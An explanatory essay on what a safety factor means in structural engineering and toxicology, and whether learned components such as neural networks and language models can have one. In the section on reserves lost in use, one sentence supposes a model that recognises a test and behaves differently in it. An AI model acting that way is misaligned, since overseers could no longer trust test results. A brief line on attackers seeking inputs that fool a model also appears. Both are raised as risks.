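# What a safety factor could mean for a learned component

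## The safety factor in structural engineering

A safety factor measures how much stronger a structure is than its load requires. Engineers have used safety factors for bridges, boilers, lifting ropes and aircraft since the nineteenth century. Neural networks now do work in which failure also causes financial losses and sometimes deaths. A neural network used this way is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour is fitted to data by a training procedure rather than written out rule by rule by a designer. Whether a learned component can have a safety factor that a structural engineer would recognise depends on what the number means for a bridge or a rope, which is less simple than the definition suggests.

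### Capacity, demand and the reserve between them

Suppose a steel rope that breaks under a pull of 30 kilonewtons, about the weight of three tonnes, carries a load of 20 kilonewtons. The load is the demand, which is what the surroundings impose on a component. The breaking pull is the capacity, the greatest demand the component withstands without failing. The safety factor is capacity divided by demand, here 1.5, and the safety margin is capacity minus demand, here 10 kilonewtons. "Reserve" is the general word for either.

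Factor and margin can rank the same two ropes differently. A thick rope that breaks at 300 and carries 290 has the same margin of 10 as the thin one, but its factor is only 1.03, so it would snap if the load were underestimated by 5%. A factor suits errors that grow in proportion to the load, while a margin suits errors of a fixed size. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives air traffic as a case for margins, since a minimum distance keeps two aircraft from colliding and a ratio would make little sense there.

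"Without failing" also needs a definition, because a rope can fail by snapping or by stretching so far that the load touches the ground. Each way of failing has its own limit state, the condition at which a component passes from acceptable to failed. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes the limit state as a function g of the relevant variables, such as loads, dimensions and material strengths. The function is positive while the structure is acceptable and negative once it has failed. For the rope and its breaking load, g is capacity minus demand. Since each limit state has its own capacity, one component can have several safety factors. Hansson mentions one for plastic deformation (permanent bending or stretching) and another for fatigue (gradual damage from repeated loading).

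Engineers use the term "safety factor" for two quantities that are easy to confuse, the factor that is required and the factor that the finished structure has. Suppose a building code or a contract requires a factor of at least 1.5 for a hoist that lifts 20 kilonewtons. The hoist then needs a rope that can hold at least 30 kilonewtons. If the supplier stocks only 25 and 40 kilonewton ropes, the engineer buys the 40, and the hoist has a factor of 2. If years of rust then weaken the rope to 28 kilonewtons, the factor falls to 1.4 and the hoist no longer meets the requirement, even though the code and the load are unchanged.

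The achieved factor is also hard to know because, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out, most structures never collapse, so their actual strength is never observed. Engineers calculate it instead, and the result is usually too low because codes rely on simple, conservative models. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project description from the Technical University of Munich, calls the resulting extra strength hidden safety. Large projects add more of it. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) describes teams that each add a margin without knowing what the others have added, so the margins accumulate.

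The values of safety factors came from practice. Brahma and colleagues trace the written record to the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor, who in 1729 advised builders to make walls a quarter thicker to allow for unknowns. Hansson finds the term "factor of safety" in an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and a recommended factor of 2 for tension from the German railway engineer A. Wöhler in the 1860s. Boiler explosions in the following decades increased interest in the idea. The factor of 1.5 still familiar in aircraft design dates from 1932, when F. R. Shanley was responsible for giving the American airworthiness rules a rational basis. According to Brahma and colleagues, Shanley based it on existing aircraft with good service records and did not consider it fixed. It reflected what had worked for the kinds of aircraft built up to then.

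### From one factor to several

A single overall factor lumps every kind of ignorance together. An engineer can work out the weight of a concrete floor quite closely from its dimensions, but has a much vaguer idea of how many people will one day stand on it. Structural codes have therefore largely moved to partial factors, which multiply each load by a number of its own and divide each resistance by another. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the simplest form of the rule:

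load × load factor ≤ resistance ÷ resistance factor

Both factors are at least 1, and they grow with the uncertainty about the quantity they apply to. The rule usually uses a "characteristic value", which is already pessimistic. For a material, this is a strength that 95% of specimens exceed, and for a load, it is a level that the load stays below 95% of the time. Clausen and Cantwell remark that this is a vast simplification, because one value replaces a whole spread of possible ones.

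Replacing an overall factor with partial factors can change the required strength even when the total load stays the same. Suppose one beam carries 16 units of its own weight and 4 units of people, and another carries 4 and 16. With an overall factor of 1.5, both need a strength of 30. With partial factors of 1.4 on self-weight and 1.6 on people, which are typical values, the first beam needs 28.8 and the second needs 31.2. The second needs more because the weight of people is harder to predict than the weight of the beam.

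This does not make reliability completely uniform. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, a study of the European structural codes, recommends a lower factor on self-weight for materials that vary little and slightly higher factors on wind and snow. These changes are meant to bring structures with different mixes of load closer to the same reliability. Recommending them requires a measure of reliability that is independent of the factors.

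### The reliability index

Ropes from the same factory break under somewhat different loads, and the load on a rope varies from day to day. So let the rope's strength, or capacity C, and its load, or demand D, each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with means μC and μD and standard deviations σC and σD. Assume also that C and D are independent, so that a heavy load is no more likely to fall on a weak rope than on a strong one.

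The margin M = C − D is then also uncertain, and the component fails when M falls below zero. Three facts about normal distributions settle how often that happens:

1. The mean of M is the difference of the means, μC − μD.
2. The variance of M (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the variances, σC² + σD². The variances add even though the quantities subtract, because an unusually weak rope and an unusually heavy load both eat into the margin.
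3. The difference of two independent normal quantities is itself normal.

Dividing the mean of M by its standard deviation gives the reliability index β:

β = (μC − μD) / √(σC² + σD²)

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between expected conditions and failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The rope has a mean capacity of 30 and a mean demand of 20, so its safety factor, as a ratio of means, is 1.5 and its average margin is 10. If both standard deviations are 2, the denominator of β is √8, or about 2.83, so β is about 3.5 and the failure probability is about 0.0002. If both are 5, the denominator is about 7.07, so β drops to 1.4 and the failure probability rises to about 0.08. The rope is nearly 400 times as likely to break in the second case, even though its safety factor and average margin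 are the same in both.

The same formula gives the factor each rope would need. Vrouwenvelder gives the standard target for β in the European code as 3.8 over a design life of 50 years, a failure probability below one in ten thousand. The target rises to 4.3 where a failure would have grave consequences and falls to 3.3 where it would not. It specifies a period because a failure probability means little without one. To reach 3.8 with the demand still at 20 and the scatter unchanged, the steady rope needs a mean capacity of about 30.7, a factor of 1.54, and the erratic one needs about 46.9, a factor of 2.34.

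Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a report for NASA, covers the simpler case where only the stress varies and the strength is fixed. The required factor is then 1 + v × z, where v is the standard deviation of the stress divided by its mean, and z is the number of standard deviations required for the desired reliability. With v at 5%, a failure rate of one in a thousand requires a factor of 1.155, and one in a billion requires 1.30. With v at 10%, the formula gives about 1.31 for one in a thousand, so doubling v raises the required factor about as much as making failure a million times rarer.

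The same arithmetic gives the partial factors. With both standard deviations at 2, the rope is most likely to fail with capacity and demand both at 25, each 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. Vrouwenvelder calls this the design point. In problems with many variables, β is the shortest distance from average conditions to the limit state, with every variable measured in its own standard deviations. The load at the design point is 25 and the average load is 20, so the load factor is 1.25. The strength that 95% of ropes exceed is about 26.7, and dividing it by 25 gives a resistance factor of 1.07. The remaining part of the old 1.5 is the ratio of the average strength, 30, to the cautious value of 26.7. The three ratios multiply to 1.5, and there is now a reason for each of them.

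### Should probability replace the factor?

Engineers have asked for decades why anyone keeps the safety factor if the index carries more information. Elishakoff collects some of the harsher criticisms. D. Faulkner wrote that the factor had "outlived its usefulness" and become a threat to progress in design. A. M. Freudenthal thought it absurd to keep refining the analysis of stresses and then compare the result with a figure obtained by dividing by a "dubious" empirical number. Elishakoff suspects that the factor also serves design companies as a kind of personal insurance.

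In a lecture on landslide risk, Lacasse (2022) argues that a safety factor of 1.5 gives people the impression that a slope design is safe and free of uncertainty, when it is compatible with a wide range of failure probabilities. The ground in a slope is far more variable than steel. Codes nonetheless require the same factor for cases with very different levels of uncertainty, which Lacasse calls "not logical". The two ropes above illustrate the problem. One of Lacasse's cases also illustrates it, in a different way. The slope at Gjerdrum in Norway slid in December 2020 and killed eleven people. Its calculated factor was very low, but it had been low for a long time while the slope stood. The change was erosion at the foot of the slope, made worse by years of human activity upstream and around it.

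The philosophers of technology Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that it should not. They regard probabilistic analysis as a good tool for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure, and some dangers have no meaningful probability at all. They consider safety factors indispensable for those dangers.

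Hansson had laid out the reasons in the earlier paper. By the standard account, a safety factor is there to compensate for five things:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material worse than the designer foresaw
- imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Loads and materials at least vary in ways that people can measure, but test data are often too few to show which kind of curve describes the tails of their distributions. The safer the structure, the more its failure probability depends on the choice of curve. In the rope example, the normal curves can be replaced with lognormal ones, a common alternative that is slightly lopsided and allows no values below zero, while the means and standard deviations stay the same. With both standard deviations at 5, the failure probability hardly changes,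 from 0.079 to 0.077. At 2 it rises from 0.0002 to 0.00033, and at 1 it becomes about nine times as large.

The other three items on the list are mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson's more basic objection here is that it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. A good engineer includes the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

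One reply is that probability need not mean a measured frequency. Vrouwenvelder treats it as a degree of belief, so an engineer can put a number on doubts about the model as well as on the scatter in the steel, and revise it when new information comes in. That works for doubts the engineer has. But Vrouwenvelder also concedes most of Doorn and Hansson's argument, saying that methods for analysing human error are still far from being useful in structural reliability calculations. Engineers deal with overlooked hazards by other means, Vrouwenvelder says, chiefly quality assurance and "robustness", the requirement that local damage must not grow into total collapse.

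The two camps disagree less than the quotations suggest. Lacasse wants both methods. Elishakoff concludes that factors and reliability are compatible, and that engineers should derive the factors from a required reliability instead of assigning them ad hoc. In *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004), Elishakoff again favours integration, but warns that factors can create a false feeling of security. The probabilists seem clearly right about the measurable part of the problem: where data on the scatter exist, a reliability index that uses them is a better guide than a factor that ignores them. Doorn and Hansson are right that this leaves part of the problem unaddressed, but evidence from aircraft gives a reason to doubt that the factor covers that part. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate that a factor of 1.5 on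 its own corresponds to a failure probability between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which no airline could accept. Most of the safety has to come from the rest of the process, including cautious practice at every stage of design.

### Tacoma Narrows

The hardest item on Hansson's list is the unknown failure mechanism, and the best-known case of one is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. The long, slender suspension bridge moved noticeably in the wind from the start. On the morning of 7 November 1940, in the bridge's first autumn, the wind rose to 42 miles an hour. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes this wind as relatively light. In STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, the engineer Frank Griggs recounts how the deck, which had been rising and falling 38 times a minute, slowed to 12 and began to twist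 up to 45 degrees in each direction. Shortly after eleven o'clock, most of the main span fell into Puget Sound.

The federal government appointed three leading engineers to investigate. In March 1941 they reported that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered, so it had a reserve of strength as the profession then understood the term. They found no fault with the materials or workmanship.

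The bridge failed at a limit state that its reserve of static strength did not cover. A structure resists a static force by pushing back, but a flexible deck that twists in the wind also changes the angle at which the wind meets it. If the wind then adds more energy with each twist than the structure can absorb, the twisting grows until something breaks. Engineers call this torsional flutter. The American Physical Society gives it as the main explanation for the collapse, and notes that the federal investigators had considered the popular resonance explanation improbable. A bridge is protected against flutter by stiffness against twisting, the ability to absorb motion, and a deck shape that reduces the force of the wind. Stronger cables do little for any of these, so doubling the static safety factor on the cables might not have saved the bridge.

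Wind had wrecked lighter and shorter suspension bridges before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but the investigators wrote that engineers had not realised the same forces would affect a structure of its size. Older long bridges had been wider, deeper and heavier, which protected them from flutter without anyone having to calculate it. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the main span, had a better theory of how a suspension bridge carries its load, and pushed it further than anyone before to justify a thinner and lighter deck. The theory was sound for static loads, but the weight it allowed him to remove had also helped protect against flutter, which no calculation had included. Optimisation can use up a reserve in this way without anyone noticing. The bridge that replaced it in 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep and grates in the deck that let the wind through.

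A safety factor protects against an unknown failure mechanism only if that mechanism uses up capacity that the factor added. A rope with a factor of 1.5 has spare strength to offset unnoticed corrosion, but that strength does not help if the hook slips off the load.

### What a learned component is

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one or more scores, for instance 0.92 for "pedestrian" and 0.08 for "no pedestrian". A neural network is a model built in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and the results become the inputs to the next layer. The weights are the adjustable numbers, and a large network has billions of them. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and scores the possible next word fragments.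 In every case, another rule turns the scores into an action, such as choosing the highest-scoring option or braking whenever the score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.5.

An algorithm sets the model's weights, rather than a person. Engineers collect training data, often examples paired with the right answers, and define a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores are far from those answers. The algorithm then changes the weights in small, repeated steps to reduce the loss. Afterwards the engineers run the model on examples they kept out of training and count the errors. A model that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 on this test data has an error rate of 1%.

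That figure is an average over one collection of examples. It predicts errors in use to the extent that the inputs in use resemble the collection. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, the photographs in the test showed dry streets at noon, but the car is now driving through snow at dusk. The model's weights have not changed since the test, and it still returns scores, but the 1% error rate was measured only under the test conditions. The error rate in the snow could be 2% or 40%, and there is no way to know from the original test which it is.

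## What a safety factor for a learned component would require

The steel rope has a safety factor because five things are true of it. Engineers seldom mention them, since nearly every rope and beam satisfies them. To divide the breaking pull by the load, an engineer needs both in the same unit, and needs some way to find out what the breaking pull is. The result is useful only if ropes with a higher factor break less often. Buying a stronger rope helps only if the load does not grow to match it. And the rope on the hoist has to be about as strong as the ropes in the test. In general terms, a safety factor requires that:

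1. demand and capacity share a unit
2. someone can find the point of failure, or at least bound it
3. more reserve means fewer failures
4. demand does not depend on the component's reserve
5. the reserve measured in testing is still there in use

If a component fails to meet one of these conditions, people can still give it a number and call that a safety factor, but the number will not serve the same purpose as the rope's safety factor.

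### The conditions one at a time

A camera system that reads road signs from a moving car could have a safety factor much like the rope's. If its testers find that it reads signs reliably until fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, and visibility on the car's route never falls below 150 metres, then demand and capacity are both fog densities. Fog density is roughly inversely proportional to visibility, so the system can cope with fog 1.5 times as dense as any it will meet.

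The testers might also report that the system reads 99% of signs correctly where the contract requires 98%. These two figures share a unit too, but neither measures the demands on the camera, which are fog, dirt and low sun. Brahma and colleagues collected two definitions from the engineering literature that distinguish these cases. A performance margin is the gap between actual and required performance while the inputs and the environment stay within the specification. A design margin concerns how extreme the inputs can become before the component stops working as intended. Beating the contract by one percentage point is a performance margin, which doesn't show how much fog the camera can tolerate.

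Much software has no scale like fog density. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that software engineers did not know how to characterise the "stress" of a program's environment, even well enough to relate one environment to another. A language model that answers questions from the public is a current example. Some questions are harder for it than others, but there is no agreed unit for measuring both the hardest question it can answer and the hardest one it will get.

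An engineer can find the load at which a rope fails by pulling a few ropes from the batch until they snap. To keep the rope, the engineer can instead hang 25 kilonewtons from it, and if it holds, its capacity is at least 25. This works because a rope that holds 25 kilonewtons will also hold 15. The sign reader may not behave like that. It might read a sign at a visibility of 120 metres, misread it at 110 because of a particular patch of glare, and read it again at 100. Littlewood and Strigini similarly attribute software failures to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than to too much of some identifiable stress. Testers cannot search all the combinations, since even a black-and-white image 28 pixels on each side has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits.

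A stronger rope holds every load that a weaker one would have held, so for a rope, more reserve means fewer failures almost by definition. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the reserve could be the distance between an input and the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. A photograph far on the "dog" side of the boundary seems safer to classify than one right beside it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, accept distance as a guide where training data are plentiful. Where there are none, they argue, the position of the boundary may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model, and distance from it is "fairly meaningless". An animal of a kind absent from the training data can fall far on the "dog" side.

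Even a rope breaks the fourth condition slightly, because it has to hold up its own weight. In a deep mine shaft, the 30-kilonewton rope might weigh 2 kilonewtons, which raises the demand from 20 to 22 and lowers the factor from 1.5 to 1.36. A rope with twice the cross-section has a capacity of 60 but weighs 4, so its factor is 2.5 instead of 3. The engineer can allow for this because the weight is easy to calculate. It is harder to allow for what people do. Suppose a hospital gives a new scan-reading model only routine cases. If the model does well, the hospital may add difficult cases, then harder ones each time the developer improves the model, so the number of missed tumours may never fall. An attacker who searches for inputs that the model gets wrong breaks the condition more directly.

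A rope usually loses strength slowly, and an inspector can look for the damage. Designers also plan for decline. Brahma and colleagues, for example, list the "service margin" of ships, which is extra performance to make up for weather and deterioration over a stated period. A model's weights do not wear out, but distribution shift, a change in the inputs it receives, can still remove its reserve. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Such a system could do very well on test photographs from the same collection and then miss a bear in summer. The report describes a similar problem with medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then used in hospitals with a very different mix of patients, such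 as veterans or people from rural areas. A model that can recognise a test and behave differently in it would be worse still.

### Continuity and smoothness

If a floor holds 10 tonnes in one test and 30 in another, engineers conclude that it will hold 20, so they do not test it with every load it will carry. Software engineers have long doubted that tests of a program support the same kind of inference.

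Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained the doubt in a set of essays submitted with a resignation from a US panel on computing for missile defence. Traditional engineering deals mostly with systems described by continuous functions, in which a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output, so the system can hold "no hidden surprises". Early digital devices were not continuous, but they had few enough states for engineers to test every one. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of repeated small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition, so neither kind of exhaustive testing works on it.

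Changing a single bit can greatly change what a program does. If a program stores a temperature of 100 degrees as a 16-bit number and the highest bit flips, the program reads 32,868 degrees and may shut down a plant that was running normally. A program that passes tests at 100 and 102 degrees may still fail at 101, because a programmer may have written a separate rule for that value. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. An ordinary amount of testing would miss most of those faults. In *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) still counted methods for testing software reliability among the most controversial issues in high technology.

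The contrast with older engineering makes bridges look slightly more reliable than they are, since the deck at Tacoma Narrows was also a continuous system and it collapsed. Parnas does add that the components must stay within their normal operating range.

A neural network resembles a bridge more than a conventional program in that its scores usually vary continuously with its input, because weighted sums are continuous and so are the nonlinear functions usually applied to them. If the brightness of the pixels in a photograph changes gradually, the scores change without a jump. They can still change very steeply. If each of 20 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the whole network can magnify it about a million times. The rule that turns scores into actions then adds a jump, since the car brakes at a score of 0.501 for "pedestrian" and drives on at 0.499. With a language model,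 the input is discontinuous too, because there is nothing halfway between "do" and "do not".

So a learned component needs something stronger than continuity. The National Academies describe it as a form of smoothness. The training data are the component's only full specification, and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification always has gaps. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between training examples will produce a response between the right answers for those examples. If the training photographs show a stop sign from 20 metres and from 40, the model should recognise it from 30. The National Academies informally call this interpolation and note that it is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

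Some such looseness seems unavoidable, because it is not obvious what "between" means for photographs. Averaging the two stop-sign pictures pixel by pixel produces an image with a large faint sign and a small faint sign, which no camera on the road would record. It is more useful to define "between" by distance, angle or light, and testers have to choose those scales themselves. If the assumption holds along the scale they choose, tests at a reasonable number of points can bound the point of failure. The camera and the fog would then satisfy the second condition after all.

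The assumption does not cover inputs that differ from the data in a way nobody thought of. A common defence is a novelty detector, which compares the model's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. But deep networks learn to represent only what their training task requires, so if the new object differs in a way that never varied in training, the detector may not flag it. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned components depends on the training data covering every important kind of variation, and that nobody can check this before deployment. A structural engineer also assumes that the floor behaves predictably between 10 and 30 tonnes, but has a theory of bending to support the assumption, while the sign reader's developers have mostly the results of more tests.

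### Varshney and Alemzadeh's ratio

The review by Brahma and colleagues excluded software, but Varshney and Alemzadeh asked what form each standard strategy of safety engineering would take in machine learning. Their version of one strategy, the safety reserve, is the most direct proposal for a safety factor in a learned component. Varshney had already presented it in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016).

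It starts from a model's risk, which in machine learning means its expected loss. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the risk is simply the error rate. The risk depends on conditions that the developer does not know in advance, such as the weather or the mix of cases, and θ stands for those conditions. R(h, θ) is the risk of the model h under conditions θ. R\*(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could achieve if its developer had known θ beforehand. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose choosing h so as to limit or minimise one of two quantities:

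worst ratio = the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

worst difference = the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)

Suppose the sign reader misreads 2% of signs in clear weather, where the best possible model would misread 1%, and 12% in fog, where the best possible model would misread 8%. The ratio between the two error rates is worse in clear weather (2, compared with 1.5 in fog), but the difference is worse in fog (4 percentage points, compared with 1 in clear weather). A developer would therefore work on clear weather to reduce the worst ratio, but on fog to reduce the worst difference.

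Either version can favor a different model than ordinary training, which minimizes average error. Suppose a rival model makes errors on 1.2% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 95% of the driving is in clear weather, the rival has the lower average error, 2.1% against 2.5%, and a developer who looks only at the average would choose it. But its worst ratio is 2.5 and its worst difference is 12 points, so the original model is better by Varshney and Alemzadeh's criterion. If the car moves to a coast where half the driving is in fog, the original makes errors on 7% of signs and the rival on 10.6%. Varshney also argues that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, the average error over a large population matters less than the worst error those patients might face.

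This is real protection against distribution shift, but the quantity it controls is regret, the decision theorist's term for how much worse a choice turned out than the best one available. A third row of invented figures shows how far that can be from a safety factor:

| Conditions | Model's error | Best achievable error | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 point |
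| Fog | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 4 points |
| Dense fog | 44% | 40% | 1.1 | 4 points |

Suppose the car is unsafe whenever the system misreads more than 5% of signs. By that standard, the model fails in fog and fails badly in dense fog. Yet the ratio improves as the weather gets worse, because the best possible model also makes more errors. A rope with a ratio of 1 is about to break. Here, a ratio of 1 means that nobody could have built a better model, but the car is still unsafe if the best possible model misreads 40% of signs.

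The numerator and the denominator share a unit, but both are error rates, not a capacity and a demand. The 5% limit appears nowhere in the formula, so no value of the ratio marks failure, and a better ratio need not mean fewer failures. The proposal does best on the fifth condition, since a bound on the worst case still holds when clear weather turns to fog, but the bound covers only the conditions that the developer listed. The developer also needs to know the best achievable error for each of them, which usually means guessing from the best model so far. If the guess for fog changes from 8% to 10%, the ratio there drops from 1.5 to 1.2, even though the car misreads as many signs as before.

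Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe what they call a different sort of safety factor, for fairness. It limits the risk of harm to a protected group to, say, 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Error rates of 10% for the protected group and 8% for everyone else meet that limit, and so do rates of 50% and 40%. This factor, too, compares one performance with another. A safety factor for the sign reader would have to be based on how dense the fog can get before the error rate passes 5%.

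### Toxicology's uncertainty factors

Toxicologists cannot ethically look for the point of failure by poisoning people until they fall ill, so they test animals and record the highest dose at which they observe no harm. They then divide that dose by a series of conventional numbers, called uncertainty factors, to get a dose that is unlikely to put people at appreciable risk.

Clausen and Cantwell list the usual divisors. One, commonly 10, allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the test animals. Another, also commonly 10, allows for people who are more sensitive than most, such as pregnant women. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, these two factors give a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for people. Experts can add more divisors if the study was short, the data have gaps, or they have other doubts.

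*Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the ratio of the maximal burden "not believed to cause damage" to the highest burden allowed, a definition that fits both ropes and doses. But *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) compares structural engineering with toxicology and finds no sign that the two disciplines had ever discussed safety factors with each other. They shared several problems, including how to distinguish variability from lack of knowledge. Toxicology's two factors of ten illustrate the distinction. One covers differences in sensitivity among people, and the other covers the gap between rats and people, which may be a fixed amount that nobody has measured.

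Toxicologists do without two of the five conditions. First, they do not have to find or bound the point of failure in people. Even in rats, the no-effect dose is weaker evidence than its name suggests. If none of ten rats falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. Second, the reserve measured in testing does not have to be there in use. Toxicologists expect to lose some of it between the rat and the human, so they divide the dose in advance to compensate.

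The other conditions still apply. Doses and limits are both measured in milligrams per kilogram, and the amount of a substance in someone's drinking water does not normally depend on how sensitive that person is to it. The rule also works only if smaller doses are at least as safe as larger ones, which Clausen and Cantwell call the monotonicity assumption. They note that this assumption is controversial because there is evidence that some substances cause more of a particular harm at a low dose than at a higher one. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson raise the related problem of countervailing risks, where protecting against one danger increases another. For instance, a strict limit on a preservative may lead to people eating spoiled food.

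Without the two conditions, the divisors need some other justification. Clausen and Cantwell show the difficulty with an invented study of a substance that causes blindness. The no-effect dose in rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram, so the conventional factor of 10 between species gives a limit of 0.4 for humans. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33, with at least 90% confidence. The conventional rule therefore allows a dose that the analysis cannot show to be harmless. The rule may still be sensible, since people need some answer about what they can safely eat and drink. Clausen and Cantwell also point out that regulators have gradually adjusted some safety factors over many years, presumably in response to accidents and new research, and that the values may be well founded even where the reasons for them have been lost.

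An engineer could treat a learned component in the same way. If a warehouse robot never drops a 10-kilogram box in simulation, the engineer might divide that weight by 2 for the difference between simulation and reality, and by 2 again for unfamiliar boxes, to set a limit of 2.5 kilograms in the warehouse. Weight suits this method because lighter boxes are generally easier to hold. But no long record supports these factors of 2, and there is little time to build one when developers replace their models every few months. The method is harder to apply to error rates. A factor of 10 would turn the 1% error rate from the dry streets at noon into an assumed 10% for snow at dusk, which is ample if the true rate is 2% but far too low if it is 40%.

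## Conservative thresholds and enlarged outputs

An engineer who cuts a warehouse robot's weight limit from 10 kilograms to 2.5 moves a setting in the direction believed to be safe, without changing the robot itself. Developers can do the same with a neural network's output. They can make a car brake when the score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.5, or enlarge the box that the network draws around a pedestrian so that the car keeps clear of a wider area. The threshold and the box margin are both numbers that someone chooses after training and can adjust towards caution without changing the model's weights. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on building controllers from written requirements, calls such a number a "conservativeness parameter". The reserve it provides depends on how wrong the model can be and on whether more caution is safer.

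### The cost-based threshold

Suppose a network gives a probability p that a pedestrian is in the car's path. Braking for nothing costs F, and driving on towards a real pedestrian costs M. Braking is a mistake only if nobody is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of driving on is p × M. Braking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 0.01. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) expresses the same rule using λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. The threshold is then 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 99 again gives 0.01.

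A threshold of 0.01 contains no reserve, even though it looks cautious next to 0.5, because it is the break-even point for a network whose probabilities are correct. It is like a rope whose breaking strength equals its load. If the network outputs 0.008 when the true probability is 0.02, the car drives on when it should have braked.

Lowering the braking threshold from 0.01 to 0.002 creates a fivefold reserve. If the true probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.01, the car still brakes as long as the network understates it by no more than a factor of five. But a pedestrian half hidden by glare might get a score of 0.0001, and the car would then drive on even if the true probability were 0.5, which is 5,000 times higher. The reserve also leads to more unnecessary braking. Suppose braking unnecessarily counts as a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian as a loss of 99. Among 1,000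 situations in which the probability really is 0.002, two contain a pedestrian, so braking every time gives a total loss of 998, while driving on would give 198.

So the factor of 5 is a guess until someone measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Taylor and colleagues measured this for a detector that finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images. A second model turned the detector's outputs into probabilities. In fog, about 17% of the candidates with a stated probability near 9% were real objects, an error that a factor of 2 would have covered. But the detector missed between 11% and 18% of objects entirely, even though it kept every candidate with a score of at least 0.001, so no practical threshold would have made the car brake for them.

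### Conformal risk control

Instead of guessing a factor, developers can choose the setting by trying it on cases with known answers. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this with a statistical guarantee. They usually widen a model's answer, for example from one label to a set of labels, until the widened answer contains the truth at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from right-or-wrong answers to other losses, such as the fraction of pedestrians that a detector misses in an image. The procedure has four steps:

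1. Choose a loss that lies between 0 and some maximum B, and that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.
2. Choose a target α for the expected loss.
3. Run the model on n calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training, and work out the average loss at each setting.
4. Take the least cautious setting that satisfies the condition below.

n/(n + 1) × average calibration loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

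With 999 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 1%, the condition is that the total loss plus 1, divided by 1,000, must be no more than 0.01. If the loss in each case is either 0 or 1, the setting may produce a loss in at most 9 cases.

The extra 1 stands for the case the model has not seen yet. The formula counts it as a loss in advance, which gives at most 10 losses among 1,000 cases. The argument also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but a thousand frames of a car driving into thickening fog are not. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely to be among the 10 than any other, so its chance of being a loss is at most 10 in 1,000.

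One gap remains, because the developer chose the setting without seeing the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues close it by comparing the chosen setting with the one the developer would have picked after seeing all 1,000 cases, including the new one. The chosen setting is always at least as cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the guarantee also holds for the chosen setting.

This argument holds even for a poor model, though the resulting setting is more cautious. The amount of data matters because B/(n + 1) alone must not exceed the target. A target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration cases with no losses, and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

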